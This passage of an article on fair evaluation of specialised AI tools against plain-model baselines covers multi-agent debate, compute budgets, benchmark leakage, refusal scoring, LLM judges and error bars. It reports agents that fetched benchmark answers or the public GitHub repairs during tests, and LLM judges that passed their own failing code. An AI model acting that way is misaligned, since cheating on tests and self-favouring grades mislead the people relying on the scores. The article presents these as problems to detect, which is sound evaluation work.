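Both sides had 2,000 game actions, but thinking and building tools did not count towards that limit. Opus made about 169 calls per game to read, edit or run parts of its workflow, compared with 24 in the version that only kept notes. The result shows a gain at equal actions, and the gain at equal tokens could be smaller. In a second set of five games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, each side had 12 hours instead. Rewriting the workflow raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

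### Simple sampling at $20 a problem

In mathematical search, every system can fairly use a correctness test, because a short program can check a proposed solution exactly. Gideoni and colleagues used nine problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, to compare ShinkaEvolve with the two simple programs from their circle-packing experiment. The program that draws independent solutions matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the one that shows the model a few earlier solutions did so on six.

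Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three systems cost more than $70 each time. Four or six out of nine is therefore weak evidence about which system is better. It is stronger evidence against a large advantage for the complicated search, especially since they had adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results.

The researchers also found that restating one problem helped all three systems more than the choice between them did. Every method had reached the same bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After the restatement let the programs search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. If a specialised tool's maker had restated the problem but left the baseline with the old version, the comparison would have credited the tool's search method with an improvement that came from the maker's mathematics.

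### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

A tool's developers usually try many versions and keep the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck, and luck inflates it more as they try more versions.

Suppose 50 workflows would each get 40% of questions right in the long run. On a small practice set, chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of four points. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 49% on average, compared with about 45% if there were only five workflows. A fresh test of the winner would still give 40% on average, so the nine-point improvement the developers may believe they have found is due to chance.

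Gideoni and colleagues saw this happen with systems that design workflows automatically. Each workflow answered questions from AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and could call the small model GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 candidate workflows, and a simple program that proposed each workflow independently of the others tested 50. Both systems, and an older one called ADAS, scored each candidate on three passes through the 2024 competition and kept the best.

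The chosen workflows scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 competition than they had in the search. The questions may have been harder, but plain majority votes over five or ten answers lost only about five points, and this method had not been selected from a large field. It also beat all the automatically designed workflows on the 2025 questions.

Running the chosen workflows ten times on each competition separated the effect of luck on their scores from the effect of question difficulty. Scores fell on the 2024 questions too, although neither the workflows nor the questions had changed. The simple program's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's workflow had a 49% chance of beating a run of the simple program's workflow.

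The remedy is to give every candidate a short test, then give the best fifth or so a longer one with fresh runs. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that this costs half as much as giving every candidate the long test. With this two-stage selection, the simple program found a workflow that did about as well on the 2025 questions as a vote over ten answers.

Fresh runs on the same questions remove only the luck that comes from random variation between runs. A workflow may also happen to suit those questions, which developers can detect only by testing it on questions they didn't use to choose it. A published comparison should therefore include how many versions the developers tried and which questions they used to choose between them.

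### Teams of agents

Many specialised tools divide the work among several agents, each a separate series of model calls with its own role. The agents may debate an answer, criticise each other's answers or pass on parts of the task. These steps take extra calls, so a single answer from the plain model is a poor baseline.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies. It found 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer drawn at temperature 0 and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. In 53 of those cases, the team did not beat the baseline with several samples.

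One of the nine, a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, is a particularly clean test. Five agents answered each question, read each other's answers and then answered again. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a vote over the five initial answers averaged 74.7%, about 3 points higher than the 71.5% averaged after debate. One agent alone averaged 67.0%, so comparing the debate only with a single agent would make debating appear to add 4.5 points.

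Counting calls also understates how many tokens a debate uses. Suppose a prompt takes 500 tokens and an answer another 500. Five agents in two rounds make ten calls, which use 10,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' 500-token answers, which adds another 10,000 tokens in total. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers, so a token-matched baseline should vote over 20 answers.

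Exact matching is often impossible, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for unequal budgets. Showing that a team beats a baseline because of its teamwork requires a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question as the team did, while showing that teamwork brought no gain requires a baseline that used no more than the team.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent designs and a single agent on ten benchmarks, with 3,302 questions and three runs of each system. All seven systems used GPT-4.1, with the same tools and scoring.

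| System | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

By the rule above, ChatEval and LLM-Debate brought no overall gain on these questions, since they used more tokens than the single agent and still scored lower. The result for Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen is less clear, because they used at most half as many tokens. EvoAgent's lead of three points appeared in all three runs, but EvoAgent used 27% more tokens. The single agent never got extra attempts, so the study did not test whether a few more would have closed the gap. About two thirds of EvoAgent's net gain came from one benchmark, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

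ChatEval's records suggest that discussion can do harm by replacing right answers with wrong ones. In the 371 school mathematics problems where Fu and colleagues could read the first agent's answer, discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones.

The ranking changed on GAIA, the benchmark of web and file tasks described earlier. Jarvis solved 46.7% of 165 tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent scored slightly lower than the single agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Each result comes from one run, so these results are less certain than the others. But extra tokens cannot explain Jarvis's higher score, so its division of labour may have helped with this kind of task.

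In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams of agents. A message written from a set of documents cannot contain more information about the answer than the documents do, so an agent that makes perfect use of the documents can do at least as well as one that sees only other agents' messages. In their experiments, they gave a single agent and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

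The argument has limits. Real models use long or cluttered documents imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those cases. The argument also covers only information, not computation. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, a model can improve by working longer on material it already has, and discussion is one way to work longer. Experiments are needed to show whether discussion works better than independent tries.

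### Attempts, tokens, money or time

Systems with equal budgets in one unit, such as calls, usually have unequal budgets in another, such as dollars. Suppose the dosing tool makes three calls per question, leaving aside the short call that writes the search query. Each call takes in 500 tokens of question and instructions plus a 3,000-token dosing page, and produces 500 tokens of output. One try by the plain model is the same call without the page. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the tool costs 9 cents per question and the plain model 1.5 cents per try.

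The tool scores 78%. The plain model's scores below, each from a vote over all its tries, are invented.

| What the evaluator holds equal | Tries for the plain model | Plain model's score | Tool's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 | 76% | 2 points |
| Money | 6 | 78% | None |
| Tokens | 12 | 79% | −1 point |

Each row is useful for a different question. Matching attempts shows whether the search and the calculator improve each try. A hospital's finance department cares about matching money. Matching tokens comes closer to matching the amount of computing, but it assumes that reading a page takes as much computing as writing one. If time is the limit, the plain model can make all its tries at once, so even 12 take little longer than one.

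The choice of unit affects the results of real comparisons too. In Gideoni and colleagues' study of mathematical problems, the two simple programs finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The simple programs looked slightly worse when the researchers counted candidate programs instead of dollars, because each of ShinkaEvolve's candidates cost less. Since the unit matters, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports results under two budgets. Its agent team did not beat a single agent with the same number of model calls. The two tied when they had the same number of complete attempts, which gave the team two to three times as much compute.

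Prices can change a ranking even when the systems stay the same. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for the models with the best accuracy for a given number of tokens or dollars on nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, which they ran on eight of them, was among the best on three by tokens but on only one by dollars, because it cost several times as much per token as its rivals. Prices also change over time. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a report in dollars should also give the token counts and the date of the price list.

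Token counts can also mislead. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three general coding agents on 50 tasks. They divided each agent's total tokens, including those used on failures, by the number of tasks it solved.

| Agent | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
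| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their success rates differed by only 2 and 8 points. The size of this gap is somewhat suspect. With Qwen, Goose's figure works out at about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. A coding agent normally sends its instructions and history each time, and 750 tokens would barely hold them. The agents also report usage differently. Goose gives only a total, while the other two counts include cached tokens, which are repeated text the provider has already processed. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust but mention accounting differences as one possible cause.

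Cached tokens are usually much cheaper than uncached ones, so using 40 times as many tokens does not necessarily cost 40 times as much. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) priced cached input, new input and output separately for three coding agents, including OpenCode. With some models, the most expensive agent cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another model it cost three to four times as much. Evaluators should therefore take all three token counts from the model provider's responses rather than from the agent's own summary.

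The budget an evaluator sets may also differ from what a system uses. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini 2.5 produced far less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, while a team's many calls produced more under the same limit. Matching the limits would therefore not have matched the work done. Evaluators can show this difference by reporting actual use alongside the limit, and by plotting the baseline's score at one, three, ten and more tries. The plot also lets readers pick the budget that matches their own.

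### Test questions in the tool and on the web

Matching attempts, compute and feedback doesn't make a comparison fair if one side already has the test answers. The answers may be in the tool itself. Kapoor and colleagues ran a customer-service agent from the official code of a benchmark called TAU-bench. The agent's prompt contained worked examples, some of which were questions from the test. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the records, and they discarded the agent's results.

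Leaks can also build up unintentionally when a developer adds an instruction each time the tool fails on a benchmark task. Harness evolution automates this process. In Wang and colleagues' runs with test cases, one edit specified the exact version of a program to install for one task, and another added facts about a particular dataset to the prompt. These edits turned failures into passes, but they would be of little use on any other task.

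The split into 45, 10 and 34 tasks is a good model for avoiding this. Developers build the tool on one set, choose between versions on another, and run the held-out questions once at the end. If they change the tool after looking at its failures on those questions, they need new questions for the next test. Kapoor and colleagues argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that what to hold out also depends on what the tool is claimed to do. A tool for one kind of task needs unseen questions of that kind, while a tool meant to handle a whole field needs unseen kinds of task.

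A buyer can rarely find out what a commercial maker used for tuning, so the best protection is to write new questions, even if there are only enough for a small test. For the dosing tool, a pharmacist could write some from manufacturers' pages that the public benchmark does not cover. If the tool leads by 18 points on the public questions but by only 3 on the new ones, tuning on the public questions is a likely explanation, although the new questions may also differ in difficulty.

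Agents with web access can also find the test answers online. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer in a copy of the dataset or a research paper. The problem was far larger in Liu and Han's coding tests, which used tasks from real software projects whose repairs are public. In early runs with web access, 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the actual repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and repeated the test with no network connection except to the model.

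Cutting off internet access suits software repair, where the agent already has the code it needs, but it would disable a tool whose main strength is searching the web or a document collection. For such a tool, the evaluator can give both sides a saved copy of the documents, or block the sites that host the benchmark and its answers. Blocking can miss copies on other sites, so the evaluator should also search the run records for the benchmark's name and for long passages from its questions. The baseline needs the same checks, because a baseline agent that finds the answer key can make a good specialised tool look useless.

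## Score both sides by the same rules

To score both systems' replies, the evaluator has to find the answer in each one, decide how refusals and crashes count, and choose who grades. Any of these steps can favour one side, so the evaluator should settle the rules before seeing any test results, as with the prompts.

### Finding the answer in the reply

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems with the small open model Qwen3-8B, then scored those same replies with three rules for extracting the answer. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the reply, 87.87% when it took the number after an agreed marker, and 54.59% when it searched more loosely for certain phrases or an equals sign. The difference of about 36 points came entirely from the extraction rule.

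A scoring script may find no answer because the reply isn't in the requested format, or it may find a correct answer and mark it wrong, for instance because it treats "2.00" and "2$" as different. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for 36 models by comparing the script's verdicts with those of a large language model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On mathematics, the script understated Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30 points, almost entirely because replies weren't in the requested format. On multiple-choice questions, it understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 24 points, although that model had nearly always used the right format. As a result, Qwen fell about 18 places in the ranking, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose about six.

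A scoring script developed on one side's replies may score the other side's wrongly. The dosing tool always ends with a single letter, so a script tested only on the tool would handle its replies correctly but miss a baseline reply of "250 mg twice daily". Number formats can cause similar errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available script that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. It would read the German "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1.

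The evaluator should develop the script on practice replies from both systems. After the test, someone should read every reply in which the script found no answer, plus a sample of each system's other replies. Any correction to the script should then apply to both systems.

Whether a format error should count as a wrong answer depends on how the output will be used. A pharmacist can read "250 mg twice daily", but hospital software that requires a letter can't process it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts replies with no extractable answer as wrong because it also tests whether models follow instructions. Its script first looks for the answer in the requested place, then searches for common phrases such as "the correct answer is B", and the study reports how often each step was needed.

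Zhu and colleagues propose that evaluators treat a maker's own parsing and repair of faulty output as part of the product when comparing whole systems, but apply the same parsing and repair to both sides when comparing models. To measure what a workflow adds, an evaluator can score the replies twice, once strictly and once accepting any clear answer. If the tool leads by ten points under the strict rule and three under the lenient one, seven points of its lead come from tidier output.

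### When a tool declines to answer

SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers often merge the last two grades, as *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) does, so a refusal gets the same score as a wrong answer.

Suppose a cautious version of the dosing tool declines to answer whenever its search finds no matching page. Out of 100 questions, it declines 15, gets 68 right and gets 17 wrong. The plain model answers all 100 and gets 72 right. It gets only 4 of the 15 questions that the tool declined right, and 68 of the other 85.

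| Scoring rule | Tool | Plain model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal counts as wrong | 68% | 72% | Plain model leads by 4 |
| Each system is scored on the questions it answered | 80% | 72% | Tool leads by 8 |
| Both are scored on the 85 questions that both answered | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| Each wrong answer cancels a right one, refusals count zero | 51 points | 44 points | Tool leads by 7 |

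The second rule favours the tool because it compares the tool's score on 85 easier questions with the model's score on all 100. On the questions they both answered, the two score equally well. The tool's lead under the last rule therefore comes entirely from declining questions on which the plain model gave 4 right doses and 11 wrong ones.

The value of that caution depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the tool scores 68 − 17c and the plain model 72 − 28c. The tool scores higher when c is more than 4/11, or about 0.36. For a hospital, the right penalty for a wrong dose is probably far higher than that, so it should prefer the tool if a pharmacist can look up the 15 missing answers. A service with nobody to answer the refused questions might prefer the plain model.

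If the specialised tool can decline to answer, the baseline should be able to as well. The matched prompt in the earlier section required the baseline always to choose an option, so here the prompt should allow refusals and include an explanation of how they are scored.

Some refusals come from the hosting service rather than the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Azure service can block a request under its content policy before the model generates anything, and a log that stores only answers will record this as a failed task. Customers of the same service would meet the same block, so it is fair to count it against the product, but it reveals little about the model's ability. The evaluator should log these cases separately.

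### Answers that run out of room or time

Verma also ran Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics problems with different output limits to measure how much a low limit can reduce the score. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of the replies and the model scored 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and the model scored 93.18%.

A tool that splits its work into several short calls may never reach a limit that often stops a baseline working through the whole problem in one reply. Verma recommends using practice questions to set the limit, raising it until it cuts off almost no replies and the score stops rising. The published results should still include the share of replies that each side failed to finish.

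A time limit needs the same check, unless it reflects real use. If a pharmacist would give up after two minutes, an answer that takes three is a failure. But a two-minute limit chosen to save the evaluator money may fail answers that users would have waited for.

### Three ways to count crashed runs

The GAIA experiment shows how much the treatment of crashes can matter. Partway through, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise. The error could end a run, and a patch only partly fixed the problem. This caused 314 runs to fail, all of them using Claude models in the two planning workflows. ReAct, which used a different web tool, had no such failures.

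Starace reported the results in three ways. The table shows Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions, where the defect affected 43 of the 258 planner-actor-rater runs.

| Treatment of crashed runs | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash counts as wrong | 55.8% | 69.8% | 14 points |
| Runs hit by the defect are left out | 55.8% | 83.7% | 28 points |
| Only questions that every model and workflow completed at least once | 58.3% | 72.1% | 14 points |

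The third method removed only 6 of the 86 questions and still counted crashed attempts at the rest as wrong, so its result is close to the first method's.

On the easier questions, leaving out the affected runs instead shrank the gap between Opus's best and worst workflows from 13 points to 3. ReAct had been the best workflow there, partly because the other two kept crashing.

Counting the crashes as wrong treats a fault in Anthropic's software as a weakness of the workflow. The 14-point gap is right only if all 43 crashed runs would have failed anyway. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is also doubtful. The defect caused crashes when the agent program had removed earlier web addresses from a long history to save space, so the crashed runs were probably long ones on difficult questions. If so, 83.7% is too high. Had all 43 succeeded, the gap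 would have been 31 points, so from the data alone, it could be anywhere between 14 and 31.

The first count, which includes crashes, reflects what someone relying on the system that month would have experienced. The second is probably closer to what the workflow can do once the library is fixed. Publishing both, with the number of crashes on each side, shows readers how much the result depends on which count is used.

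The best remedy is to fix the fault and repeat the crashed runs. Starace's script repeated crashed runs but not runs that had produced a wrong answer, because repeating those would have given some systems extra attempts. The 314 runs were never cleanly repeated.

Other failures are easier to classify. Anthropic rejected 1,446 requests when Starace's account ran out of credit. The workflows didn't cause those rejections, and Starace set the records aside and ran the tasks again. In 33 other attempts, the accumulated text became too long for the model, and 27 of these involved Claude Haiku in the planner-actor-rater workflow. Those attempts should count as failures because managing the history is part of what a workflow is meant to do.

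### What graders should see

A paragraph of clinical advice needs a grader because a script can't check it the way it checks a multiple-choice answer. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with three general-purpose models. They took precautions that other evaluators can copy. For each question, a program picked two of the four systems at random and showed their answers side by side in random order, in the same format and without the systems' names. The graders, 149 US physicians, compared answers to questions in their own specialty on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

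Random order matters because graders may favour whichever answer they read first. An identical format hides layout differences that could reveal which system wrote each answer, but it also removes any benefit users get from a product's own layout.

Citations are harder to deal with because their style and the choice of sources can identify a system to anyone who uses it, and about half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. But hiding the citations removes part of what a clinical tool offers. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see only the text and the rest to see the citations as well. OpenEvidence's margin on verifiability, its share of wins minus its share of losses, was 26 points without citations and 60 with them. Citations make an answer easier to check, so the increase is not necessarily bias, but we can't tell from the study how much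 of it came from physicians recognising the tool.

Length also affects grades. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy margin was +7 points when its answer was longer and −21 when it was shorter. A longer answer may contain more correct information, so evaluators shouldn't simply subtract this effect. They can report results separately for longer and shorter answers, as Feng and colleagues did. If a tool wins only when it writes more, asking the baseline for more detail might close the gap.

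### Language models as judges

Physicians' time is expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge instead. To test this approach, Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with names hidden and the order randomised. They compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse).

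| Judge | Average correlation with physicians' rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| All three models as a panel | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

Four systems form six pairs, or 30 comparisons across the five dimensions. If the averages cover all 30, Gemini ranked 22 pairs in the same order as the physicians, Claude 19, the panel 14 and GPT-5.5 12. Random guessing would match about 15. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians rated it lowest on every dimension. All three judges also reported larger differences between the systems than the physicians did.

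These correlations may make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system and differed mostly about the others, some of which were nearly tied. On accuracy, the physicians' margins for Claude and Gemini were −1.5 and −2.1 points, so reversing those two is a minor mistake. The physicians were also an imperfect standard. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they scored between 23% and 38% on four dimensions and only 9% on verifiability.

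A judge that scores its own answers highly may be right if those answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference against independent judgments of quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks outside medicine that a program can check. On a coding benchmark, they asked 12 models whether programs written by themselves and by others would pass each of 5,685 tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. But when a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say wrongly that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had.

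Part of that ratio arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 at three of the four difficulty levels. GPT-5 was the extreme case, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall ratio was 1.8, and two of the 12 judges had ratios slightly below 1. On a second benchmark, which tests whether replies follow instructions such as "no commas", most judges favoured their own replies, but the effect was much smaller and usually not statistically significant. A vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias on that benchmark but did not remove it.

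Hiding the names from judges is still worthwhile. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list, so writing style could not reveal the source. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Ordinary answers have a recognisable style, so hiding the names doesn't fully conceal their source.

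The evaluator should choose a judge from a different model family than either side's underlying model, then have people grade a sample of each side's answers to check the judge's errors separately for each system. A difference in error rates can create a false lead. Suppose both systems get 70% right, and the judge passes 10% of the tool's wrong answers but only 2% of the baseline's. The tool would score 73.0% and the baseline 70.6%, a 2.4-point difference even though the systems are equally good.

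### Rating answers singly or in pairs

Graders can rate each answer on its own against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives the correct dose", or they can compare two answers and pick the better one. Suppose both systems wrongly recommend the full dose for the 80-year-old woman with poor kidney function, but one explains it more clearly. The clearer answer wins the comparison even though both answers fail the dose criterion.

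Feng and colleagues prefer comparing answers in pairs to scoring them with a rubric, because a rubric applies the same predetermined criteria to every case. A specialist comparing two answers can consider what matters for the particular question, including points the rubric leaves out. Comparing pairs can also reveal small differences between answers that would both score four out of five.

A rubric measures how often a system meets a stated standard, regardless of what it is compared with. Unlike a win rate, it can show how often the system fails, and the evaluator can add another system later without regrading the old answers. Rubric scores may also depend less on style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that an LLM judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the verdicts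 when the judge compared answers in pairs, but only 9% when it scored each answer separately.

In another of their tests, the two answers followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style. Judges that scored each answer separately gave tied scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while judges that compared the two answers directly declared a tie in at most 7%. The judges were four older open models, so current models may be harder to distract. Frequent ties can also mean that a scoring scale is too coarse to show real differences.

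Language models that score answers with a rubric tend to favour score options at certain positions in the list, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). For most models, averaging the scores over a few random orders of the options reduces the error.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had the same clinicians score answers and choose between them. In 5,168 blinded comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness 46% of the time and no higher on accuracy 39% of the time. Most of these cases were ties, since the preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in only 4% of comparisons and on accuracy in 2%. Clinicians therefore rarely chose an answer they considered less safe. When two answers seemed equally safe, they had to choose on other grounds, and the preferred answers tended to be longer.

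Even sincere preferences can therefore be a poor measure of danger. In that study, answers from the model that clinicians preferred most often were judged harmful or misleading in 18.0% of harmlessness ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures can't be used to rank them by safety. For a drug-dosing tool, the evaluator should ask the same graders for both preferences and rubric scores, and publish the rubric's failure rates next to the win rate.

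## Repeat the runs and test the difference

If the tool scores 65% and the baseline scores 60%, the evaluator has to decide whether chance alone could have produced the gap. The benchmark's questions are only a sample of those it could have included, and each system might answer them differently on another run. Repeating the runs reduces only the noise from varying answers, and published error bars often leave out the noise from the choice of questions.

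### Two sources of noise in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted standard methods from other sciences to language model benchmarks, and most later work builds on that paper. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. Each question has a success rate for a given system, which is the share of runs that the system would get right in the long run. With n questions and K runs of each:

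variance of the mean score = (variance of the questions' success rates + average within-question variance / K) / n

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how much the answers to the same question vary between right and wrong, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score the system would get on the entire pool.

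Suppose a version of the dosing benchmark has 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard. The baseline gets the easy ones right 90% of the time and the hard ones 30% of the time, so its long-run score is 60%. Both success rates differ from that average by 0.3, so their variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-question variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy question and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a hard one, or 0.15 on average. With one run, the variance of the score is (0.09 + 0.15) / 200 = 0.0012, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. Even with unlimited runs, it would still be 2.1 points, because another 200 questions might be easier or harder.

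The first term matters whenever the benchmark is meant to measure a wider ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rare exception, a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. A learner who only needs to pass that test can ignore all other questions.

### Comparing the systems question by question

The tool also gets the easy questions right 90% of the time, but the hard ones only 40% of the time. Its long-run score is 65%, so the true gain is 5 points.

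An evaluator could work out a standard error for each score, square both, add them and take the square root. This unpaired method treats the two systems as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and a hard question pulls both scores down. A paired comparison subtracts the baseline's result from the tool's on each question, which removes the difficulty they share:

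variance of the mean difference = (variance of the differences in success rate + baseline's average within-question variance / K + tool's average within-question variance / K) / n

In the example, the difference in success rate is 0 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones, so its average is 0.05 and its variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The average within-question variance is 0.15 for the baseline and (0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.165 for the tool. With one run, the variance of the average difference is (0.0025 + 0.15 + 0.165) / 200, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. With five runs, the standard error is 1.8 points. The unpaired calculation replaces the 0.0025 with the sum of the variances of the two sets of success rates, 0.09 + 0.0625, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points with five runs.

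A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gain. Evaluators usually call a gain statistically significant if this interval excludes zero. The table shows the interval for an observed gain of 5 points, and the chance that the whole experiment would find a significant gain.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
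| Paired, one run | 4.0 points | −2.8 to 12.8 | 24% |
| Unpaired, five runs | 3.3 points | −1.4 to 11.4 | 21% |
| Paired, five runs | 1.8 points | 1.5 to 8.5 | 79% |

With one run, the evaluator would probably report no significant difference, even though the tool is better. If the result were significant, it would overstate the gain. The observed gain would have to be at least 7.8 points to count as significant, which is more than 1.5 times the true gain.

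The two methods with five runs use the same 2,000 answers. An evaluator who compares the two averages (the unpaired test) would conclude that the gain may be due to chance, while one who subtracts the scores question by question (the paired test) would conclude that the tool helps, probably by 1 to 9 points. The unpaired test detects a gain only if the observed difference is at least 6.4 points. The true gain is 5 points, and averages over five runs seldom differ by as much as 6.4, so the unpaired test detects the gain even less often than the paired test with one run.

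The evaluator can do this calculation without knowing the true success rates. For each question, the evaluator averages each system's runs and subtracts the baseline's average from the tool's. The evaluator then divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200. The result includes both kinds of noise.

Wang measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing alone reduces that to 8 points, and so does averaging over many runs. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. In most of the benchmarks Wang examined, run-to-run variation was the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison, so repeated runs are usually worthwhile.

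Readers of a published comparison seldom have the result for each question. They can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one run per question, the standard error of the paired difference is about √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is one system's score and n is the number of questions. On 300 questions with a score of 70%, that is 2.6 points, so a reader should doubt a lead of less than about 5 points. The rule is only approximate, and in the dosing example it gives 3.5 points instead of 4.0. It came from comparisons between models or agents, and it works less well on multiple-choice tests where the systems are close to guessing.

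### How much scores vary between runs

In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) ran six now-obsolete models up to 30 times on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760. They looked for the number of repeats needed so that, if all the repeats were run again, the new average score would probably fall within a range one percentage point wide. At default settings, every model needed fewer repeats on the larger set. With temperature 0 and a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough. However, the questions had one-word answers, and the range accounts only for variation between runs on the same questions.

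Reasoning models' scores on small tests vary far more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each with different seeds. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, scores varied by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. The reported gains of several newly trained models over a DeepSeek model were smaller than the spread of the DeepSeek model's own scores across runs.

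That spread is a good standard for judging a gain measured in one run, but it is too strict for a gain averaged over several. Over ten runs, the DeepSeek model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The average is more precise than a single run, with a standard error from run-to-run variation of 4.8 / √10, or about 1.5 points.

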